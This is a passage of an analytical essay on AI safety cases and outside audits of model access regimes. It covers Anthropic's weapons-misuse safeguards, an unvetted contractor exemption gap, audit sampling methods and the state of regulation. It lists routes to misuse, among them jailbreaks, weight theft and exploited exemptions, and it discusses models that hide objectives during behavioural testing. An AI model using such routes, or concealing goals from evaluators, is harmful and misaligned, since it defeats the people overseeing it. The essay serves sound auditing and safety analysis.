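The policy required safeguards that could withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In settling on its standard of significant obstacles, Anthropic rejected stricter readings, under which it would have had to guard against every path or block every attempt, as out of proportion to their benefits. It then considered seven ways to get sustained help with a weapon:

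1. using a published universal jailbreak;
2. finding an unpublished one;
3. getting an unpublished one from somebody else, for instance on the black market;
4. exploiting a trusted user's exemption;
5. stealing the model's weights;
6. using a copy that another thief has made available;
7. asking questions that look harmless.

Anthropic treated published jailbreaks as the most important threat and judged the other six unlikely.

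Anthropic gives detailed evidence about the filter. It applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 test prompts, and the filter blocked the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. To show that it could repair the filter, Anthropic trained a new version on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, although deployment could take days. Anthropic also disclosed that false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of biology questions.

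There is much less evidence about exemptions. The policy required Anthropic to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance" for trusted users. The idea dates from an October 2024 plan, still on the policy page (Anthropic, 2026), to use vetting as a "compensating control" for partners who needed adjusted safeguards. Reviewers would judge a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its work.

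In the 2025 report, Anthropic's table of requirements cites a section on access controls for this point. That section has only two sentences, which say that some users with legitimate business needs can use models without the filter and that Anthropic vets them manually. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it checks an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. It also mentions security requirements, monitoring of these customers' use and the search for leaked keys. Anthropic concludes from these measures that misuse of an exemption is unlikely.

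The report does not give the number of exempt users, the share of applicants refused or the result of any test of the vetting. Without these figures, readers cannot judge whether the vetting worked as well as a filter with a measured block rate. Anthropic published a redacted version and kept more detail in an internal one, so its own evidence may have been better. For models hosted by outside partners, Anthropic wrote that it had documented the safeguards but would not share them for confidentiality reasons.

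### A defeater nobody had listed

The contractor gap began in the same month as that report. It is closest to the fourth item on Anthropic's list, but the evidence for that item concerned customers Anthropic had vetted, and Anthropic had vetted none of the contractors.

Anthropic had said in a footnote that it would regard a period when its output filters were down and harmful requests got answers as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such periods to be rare, but one on the feedback platforms lasted eleven months.

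Anthropic had also promised to list its deployed models across surfaces, test the safeguards for consistency and act within 30 days of learning about a serious problem. None of these promises helped while the feedback platforms were missing from the list, and the 30 days could not begin until somebody noticed the problem. In the published claim tree, the claim that safeguards stay in place has a similar weakness. Part of its support is that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them, but in Anthropic's case the company's own setting turned them off.

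Ruling out seven threats supports the conclusion that the regime is safe only if the list is nearly complete. thezvi makes this objection to a different part of the August 2026 *Risk Report*, which lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and claims that the threat modelling is sufficient. He argues that solving eight problems is weak evidence about an unforeseen one if the developer prepared specifically for those eight. He is more willing to accept a fixed list for weapons production, which has known bottlenecks. But the contractors exposed a gap in the list of routes to the model, and each vendor a company hires adds new routes.

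A developer can test its list of possible defeaters in two ways. It can ask two teams to write separate lists and estimate from the overlap how many defeaters both have missed, as in a blind review of monitoring. It can also collect incidents from other companies that it did not have in mind when writing its case, and check whether each one would have contradicted a claim in the case. If an incident would not have contradicted any claim, the case is missing one.

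### When the case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. When the contractor handed over the safety case, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

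An AI developer with no known misuse could easily make the same assumption. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm a decision already made. An evaluator can detect this by asking which decisions the case changed. If the developer cannot name a launch it delayed, a tier it narrowed or a claim it withdrew because of the case, the case probably came after the decision.

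Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method. He recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the system, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. A short document would at least have made the Nimrod's open hazards harder to miss, though a new name would not have closed them.

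### Testing at the end, or designing for safety

Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers have departed from the way other industries use safety cases. In those industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write about the decision to deploy a finished model, and they tend to argue that it is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of hundreds of earlier engineering decisions, and the tests before release are only one step. If AI developers leave out the methods that made safety cases useful in other industries, they can no longer cite that success as a reason to use safety cases.

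This criticism is partly unfair to Clymer and colleagues, because the developer they describe keeps testing after release and must respond when the estimated risk rises. But it applies well to exemptions. An engineer who asked at the design stage what would happen if Anthropic's internal setting reached the wrong accounts could have separated the blocking from the logging, and the flags would then have revealed the mistake. Someone who builds the case from the finished system has to find such faults by testing.

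### What tests of behaviour can establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Laws and company policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but most tests observe only what the model does. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as one that has none, so more tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

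Some researchers call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Anthropic's 2025 claim about trusted users was fragile by the first condition because outsiders could not check it.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent testers usually lack the access to do this. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

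Seth and Sankarapu's argument casts doubt on one claim in the published tree, that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the tests. Most claims about an access regime are easier to check. A behavioural test can establish whether a cancelled key still works, though only for that key on that day. They themselves say that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with moderate consequences.

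Human users raise a similar problem. An approved customer who is waiting for the right moment to misuse the model has the same record as an honest one. This is another reason to claim that the programme would stop a dishonest user in time, rather than that its users are honest. Planted cases can test whether the programme would do so.

### The authors' wish to reach a particular answer

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that safety cases harm people's thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A team assigned to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for supporting facts and stop when it has enough. Its employer usually wants to release the model, which makes this worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is itself a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

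The August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an unusual check on how its evidence was selected. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful. It also found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not have time to address them fully in the report. Such a review can correct the selection of evidence only if it comes early enough to change the text, and in this case the reviewer was also one of the models that the report assessed.

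Assurance 2.0, which the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, guards against motivated reasoning. Whoever writes the case must search for defeaters, record each one with its answer, and finish only when no remaining doubt could plausibly change the decision. Every step of the argument should also be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be. This exposes hidden assumptions. In the programme above, for example, it would have forced the developer to add the fifth claim.

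Assurance 2.0 also assesses how well a piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One measure is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if a specific alternative is true. The table applies this measure to figures from earlier sections.

| Evidence | Claim and alternative | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the alternative is true | Ratio |
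|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers refuse all 30 invented applicants | They admit 1%, or 10% | 74% | 4% | 17 |
| No known misuse in 2,000 user-years; the developer notices every case | 2 cases per 10,000 users a year, or 20 | 67% | 2% | 37 |
| The same record; the developer notices one case in five | The same | 92% | 45% | 2 |
| Every approved firm has attested that it runs background checks | The firms run them, or do not | 100% | 100% | 1 |

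A reader who starts at even odds between the claim and the alternative should move to 17 to 1 after the first result and stay at even odds after the last. If firms must attest to join, the attestation cannot distinguish those that run the checks from those that do not. It may help the developer hold a firm to its word later, but it adds nothing to the case for safety. A team that wants a particular answer can fill many pages with such evidence, and the ratio shows when it has. But the team still chooses the alternative, and an implausible one would make weak evidence look strong.

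### Cases that change

A safety case written for a launch starts to go out of date immediately, as users, models and attacks change. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted periodic *Risk Reports* covering all its deployed models. The August report corrected the February report's rating of biological risk.

Updating also lets a developer change the standard along with the evidence. Anthropic (2026) lists four new versions of its policy between April and July 2026. One narrowed the threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a reader who compares only the conclusions of two reports cannot tell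 whether the model became safer or the test became easier. thezvi accepts that developers sometimes have to loosen a rule but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending.

A developer can reduce this problem by testing each new model against both the old and new thresholds for at least one edition. It should also keep superseded versions available, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed another part of the February report. METR published one review of the text it first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommended the original to readers.

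A report every six months is also too slow for claims that can become false overnight. The developer can connect those claims to its tests. If a marked request gets through on a contractor platform, the case should show the same day that the claim about routes has failed. The developer should decide in advance what happens next, such as closing that platform until the filter works, because a team with a deadline may otherwise persuade itself that the failure doesn't matter.

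## What an outside auditor needs

Developers' own staff can run most of the tests described so far, but they have reasons to interpret the results favorably. An outside auditor has to find out whether the access regime's rules would be adequate if everyone followed them, and whether everyone has followed them.

### Sound on paper, or working all year

Accountants separate these questions in SOC 2, a standard report on how a company protects its customers' data. In a Type I report, the auditor examines the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months.

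Suppose a company's rule is to close an employee's account on the day they leave. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the rule and confirms that a procedure exists. For a Type II report, the auditor picks 25 people from the list of everyone who left between January and June and compares each person's leaving date with the date their account closed.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), some leading AI developers already hire conventional security auditors for SOC 2 reports. These reports don't establish whether an access regime works, because SOC 2 is about protecting customers' data, and an access regime has to protect other people from the customers. A developer could get a clean Type II report while approving criminals for access. But the same auditing method would work for approvals, exemptions and bans.

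The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, gives each country two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, assessors compare the country's laws and institutions with 40 recommendations. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as stopping criminals from hiding behind companies. The two sets of ratings can differ widely. In 2022 the FATF reported that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws on identifying companies' real owners, but only about one in ten was effective in practice. The experiments with invented consultants found a similar gap among the firms that set up companies.

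Anthropic's contractor platforms had the same problem. Manually vetting exempt users was a reasonable design, but the company had not vetted the contractors. An auditor who read only the policy could have approved it, but one who asked for the vetting files of ten people whose filters were off would probably have found the problem the same day.

### Checking past decisions against the rule

To test a control over a period, the auditor samples past decisions and compares each one with the rule in force at the time. A decision that breaks the rule is a deviation.

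| Sample | What the auditor checks | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | The file held all the required evidence before access began | A firm registered eight months ago, when the rule requires a year |
| Refusals | The reviewer gave a reason that the rule allows | "Unknown company" |
| Alerts | Someone read the alert in time and recorded a decision | A reviewer closed 400 alerts in one minute |
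| Bans | The evidence supports the ban, and access ended on every route | An API key worked for three more days |
| Changes to filters | An authorised person approved the change | An engineer widened an exemption alone |

The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list. Anthropic's contractors would probably not have appeared in a file of approved exemptions, because nobody had approved them individually. The auditor should therefore take names from the servers' configuration, which determines whose filters are off, and look for the matching approvals. Checking each approval against the customer's account would reveal customers whose filters stayed off after their exemptions expired.

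If none of 59 randomly chosen approvals broke the rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all approvals did. The calculation is the same as for the invented applicants. The same conclusion requires a sample of 93 if one approval in it broke the rule, and 124 if two did. The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance, because anyone who keeps enlarging a sample until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad controls.

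The sample should also cover the period evenly. Suppose a filter was off for 30 days in a row. An auditor who checks 24 days chosen at random from the year has about a 12% chance of missing the fault. Checking two random days in every month would certainly reveal a fault lasting a whole calendar month, and would reveal one split evenly between two months about 94% of the time.

A deviation rate counts a missing date the same as a missing background check, so the auditor should report serious deviations separately. The rate also measures only whether staff followed the rule. Reviewers can follow a weak rule perfectly and still admit attackers, so the auditor also needs the results of covert tests.

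Some rules are too vague to check. If a rule allows access for "trustworthy" organisations, for example, two auditors can test it by judging the same 50 files without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the developer, the rule is too vague, and the deviation rate is a poor measure of how well the developer followed it.

### Seven kinds of evidence

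| Evidence | What it lets the auditor check | Can an ordinary account supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Admission criteria | Whether a decision followed the rule | Only the published part |
| List of exempt customers | Who has looser filters, and who approved them | No |
| Decision records | What reviewers knew, what they decided and when | No |
| Filter settings by route, with past changes | Which controls ran where, and since when | Only how the filters behave today, on routes the auditor can use |
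| Logs | Whether flags, reviews and bans happened as the developer claims | No |
| Incident files | What went wrong before, and whether the repair lasted | Only incidents that the developer has published |
| Staff interviews | How people handle cases that the rules don't cover | No |

Ordinary access to a model gives an auditor almost none of what they need to evaluate the access regime. Yet Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, and that few assess the controls around the model. More access to the model itself would not help, because even a full copy of the weights contains no record of whom the developer approved for access, or when.

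*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time as three separate things. The distinction is useful because an auditor of an access regime needs information much more than model access. Time is also often short. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be too little to trace even a few dozen approvals through several departments.

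Interviews are useful even though people can rehearse their answers, but a walkthrough is better. The auditor watches a reviewer process a real application from beginning to end, and may find that the reviewer never opens the work samples or that a sales manager can move a customer to the front of the queue.

A developer may refuse to hand over some of this evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a developer refuses without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a developer could improve its result by withholding its worst records.

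### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They argue that an audit should cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine the best-controlled product and miss a riskier internal one, or test a configuration that the developer changes the following week.

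Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The last column of the table applies the levels to an access regime.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | One system with its filters on and off, plus the company's own statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments |
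| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Any process or decision, with continuous monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, and sites inspected at short notice |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, so an audit at this level can support a claim about a filter but hardly any claim about vetting. AAL-2 is the lowest level that suits an access regime, because it is the lowest at which the auditor would see decision records. An AAL-2 auditor can detect carelessness and gaps between policy and practice, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not deliberately deceiving them. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception.

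Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were very unsure of both dates and of their cost estimates.

### What outsiders have examined so far

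Outside reviews of developers' safety reports have gone furthest at Anthropic. When METR (2025) reviewed the company's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later version for Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but recommended more analysis in places. For that review, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

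METR's updated review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, on models that automate AI research. The mistaken claim about manual vetting was in a part of the report that the review did not cover. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report could easily have trusted the vetting claim too much.

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI also let outside experts read drafts of its risk assessment and recommend changes. In 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a wider exercise on the risks from AI that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the exercise gave reviewers more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier projects. METR's later test of OpenAI's monitoring also covered the company's own AI agents.

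These reviews prove that developers can show outsiders sensitive documents and let them publish criticism. But the reviews mostly covered what the models might do, not which customers the developers admit, exempt or ban.

Few people outside a developer can order a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August edition, The Next Web reports. thezvi thinks the trust should at least do so next time. Anthropic's policy also requires external review in some cases, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for third-party audits, as Harvard's Belfer Center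 notes.

### What the law requires

| Rules | Safeguards | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers must reduce systemic risks; the Code gives access limited to vetted users as one example | Signatories need independent evaluations, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | They must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not hire any |
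| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | No compulsory audit |

The European rules call for the most outside assessment, but companies can avoid it. They choose whether to sign the Code, and one that cannot find a qualified evaluator may go without. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The Code also provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from sending the model requests to examining its internal workings. All three cover access for evaluating models, so a developer could meet the highest without giving an auditor access to any customer's files.

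California's law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Most crimes that someone might commit with an exempt account would fall below that threshold. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, which may encourage them to promise little.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many commitments contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, so an outside auditor could not count on having earlier checks to build on. The scores cover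 only what the companies wrote in these documents, and their actual practice may have been better.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to engage external evaluators. A requirement to test models would still cover less than an audit of access unless the law also gave the evaluators the seven kinds of evidence.

### A list without public criteria

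An auditor of the US government's list of trusted partners has no rule to compare decisions with. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary process for reviewing unreleased models. Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers can offer the government up to 30 days of access before release and help select the "trusted partners" who also get the model early.

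Accounts differ on who chooses the organisations that can use new models through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that the administration was dictating the choice. The White House called participation voluntary.

Officials finalised the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered or who had access to it, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Large companies had seen it, but open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The Information's *Confusion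 Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies eager to join the partner programme but confused about it.

Suppose officials approve one hospital network for access and refuse another. An auditor could confirm both decisions and find out who made them. But without a rule to compare them with, the auditor cannot call either one a deviation. The auditor could look for similar applicants who got different answers, but officials could explain any difference with a reason that nobody had written down beforehand.

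An auditor can check decisions against secret criteria only if the criteria are written down. An auditor with the right clearance could then read them, test a sample of decisions and publish how often officials deviated from the criteria, without revealing what they are. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise for model reviews, in which the government keeps its test questions classified but publishes the threshold that brings a model under review. Officials could likewise publish the conditions for becoming a partner and keep secret the intelligence they use to check an applicant.

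Private programmes have a milder version of this problem. An auditor can check whether an applicant to Anthropic's Red Team tier had a year-old business registration. But Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion, which gives an auditor no standard to check a withdrawal against. These decisions would be auditable if the company had more specific internal rules, or at least wrote down its reason for each decision at the time.

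A government auditor would also need to be independent. Officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the White House also helps select the trusted partners, the centre would be badly placed to audit those selections.

### Secrets and private logs

A detailed audit file would be valuable to attackers because it might list the exempt customers, the routes with weak monitoring and the conditions that trigger a flag. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, and in some cases regulators, get the full audit report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. METR (2025) did something similar when it compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's first sabotage report and judged the redactions justified on balance. Readers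 still have to trust METR, but that is better than trusting only the company that made the redactions.

The auditor's access creates further risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven dangers when outsiders evaluate a model, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. It matches each danger to different kinds of access and proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to the task, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them.

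These precautions are sensible, but it is uncertain how well they work. Hurel and colleagues based their severity ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not on measured incidents, and Google supported the project. Their scheme addresses model evaluations, so a developer would have to extend it to customer files. The developer should also treat the auditor's account as another access route in its inventory.

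Logs also raise a confidentiality problem because they contain customers' medical questions, source code and business plans. An auditor can reduce the intrusion by choosing a sample using only records that contain no conversation text, such as the time of a flag and the reviewer's decision, and then opening only the selected conversations. Software can remove names before the auditor reads the conversations. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share.

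Each of these measures can remove evidence. An auditor who can't see a company's name may be unable to tell whether a penetration tester had permission to attack it, and a summary may leave out a crucial sentence. Secure computing environments could let auditors analyse data without seeing it, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system only on small models outside normal service. There may be no logs to examine for customers exempt from log retention. The auditor should report what share of traffic this affects instead of just leaving that traffic out of the sample.

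### Who pays the auditor

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one next time. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of relying too heavily on a company's own checks. Brundage and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Two crashes then killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers.

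Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want a public body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, much as the United States does for auditors of listed companies. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead of the developer.

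Even an unpaid evaluator would face some pressure, because developers now grant access voluntarily and could respond to a critical report by refusing access to the next model. A legal right of access would help more than removing the fee. Insurers have good reasons to want accurate estimates, but mainly of losses they would have to cover. There is little evidence about which way of paying auditors works best, and Brundage and colleagues do not choose one. In other fields, a limit of 10% or 15% on the share of revenue from any one client keeps auditors from becoming dependent on it, but a firm that specializes in AI might be unable to meet that limit because there are so few leading developers.

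Auditors are also scarce. In early 2026, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI, and most specialised in testing models. Auditing an access regime also takes people who can review customer files, as bank auditors do. People with this skill are easier to find and could work under a lead auditor who understands AI.

### How long a result lasts

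Like a safety case, an audit becomes outdated as the regime changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as company culture, once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings continuously.

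It is hard to decide which changes should reopen the audit. When OpenAI changed what users got if they left out the Daybreak setting, it altered many users' access without altering the list of approved customers. A rule that reopened the audit after every such change might keep it open permanently, while a looser rule could miss the next contractor platform. There is no agreed threshold yet, and if the developer decides what to report, it also decides when its certificate lapses. Giving the auditor a direct feed of configuration changes would reduce that discretion.

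An advantage of a Type II audit is that a correct finding that reviewers followed the rule from January to June is still true in December, although it is weaker evidence about the present. Companies with SOC 2 reports often cover the months since the last audit by writing a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. No auditor tests this letter. A customer or regulator reading one from an AI developer should ask for a list of new vendors, models and settings since that audit, and pick a few to check.
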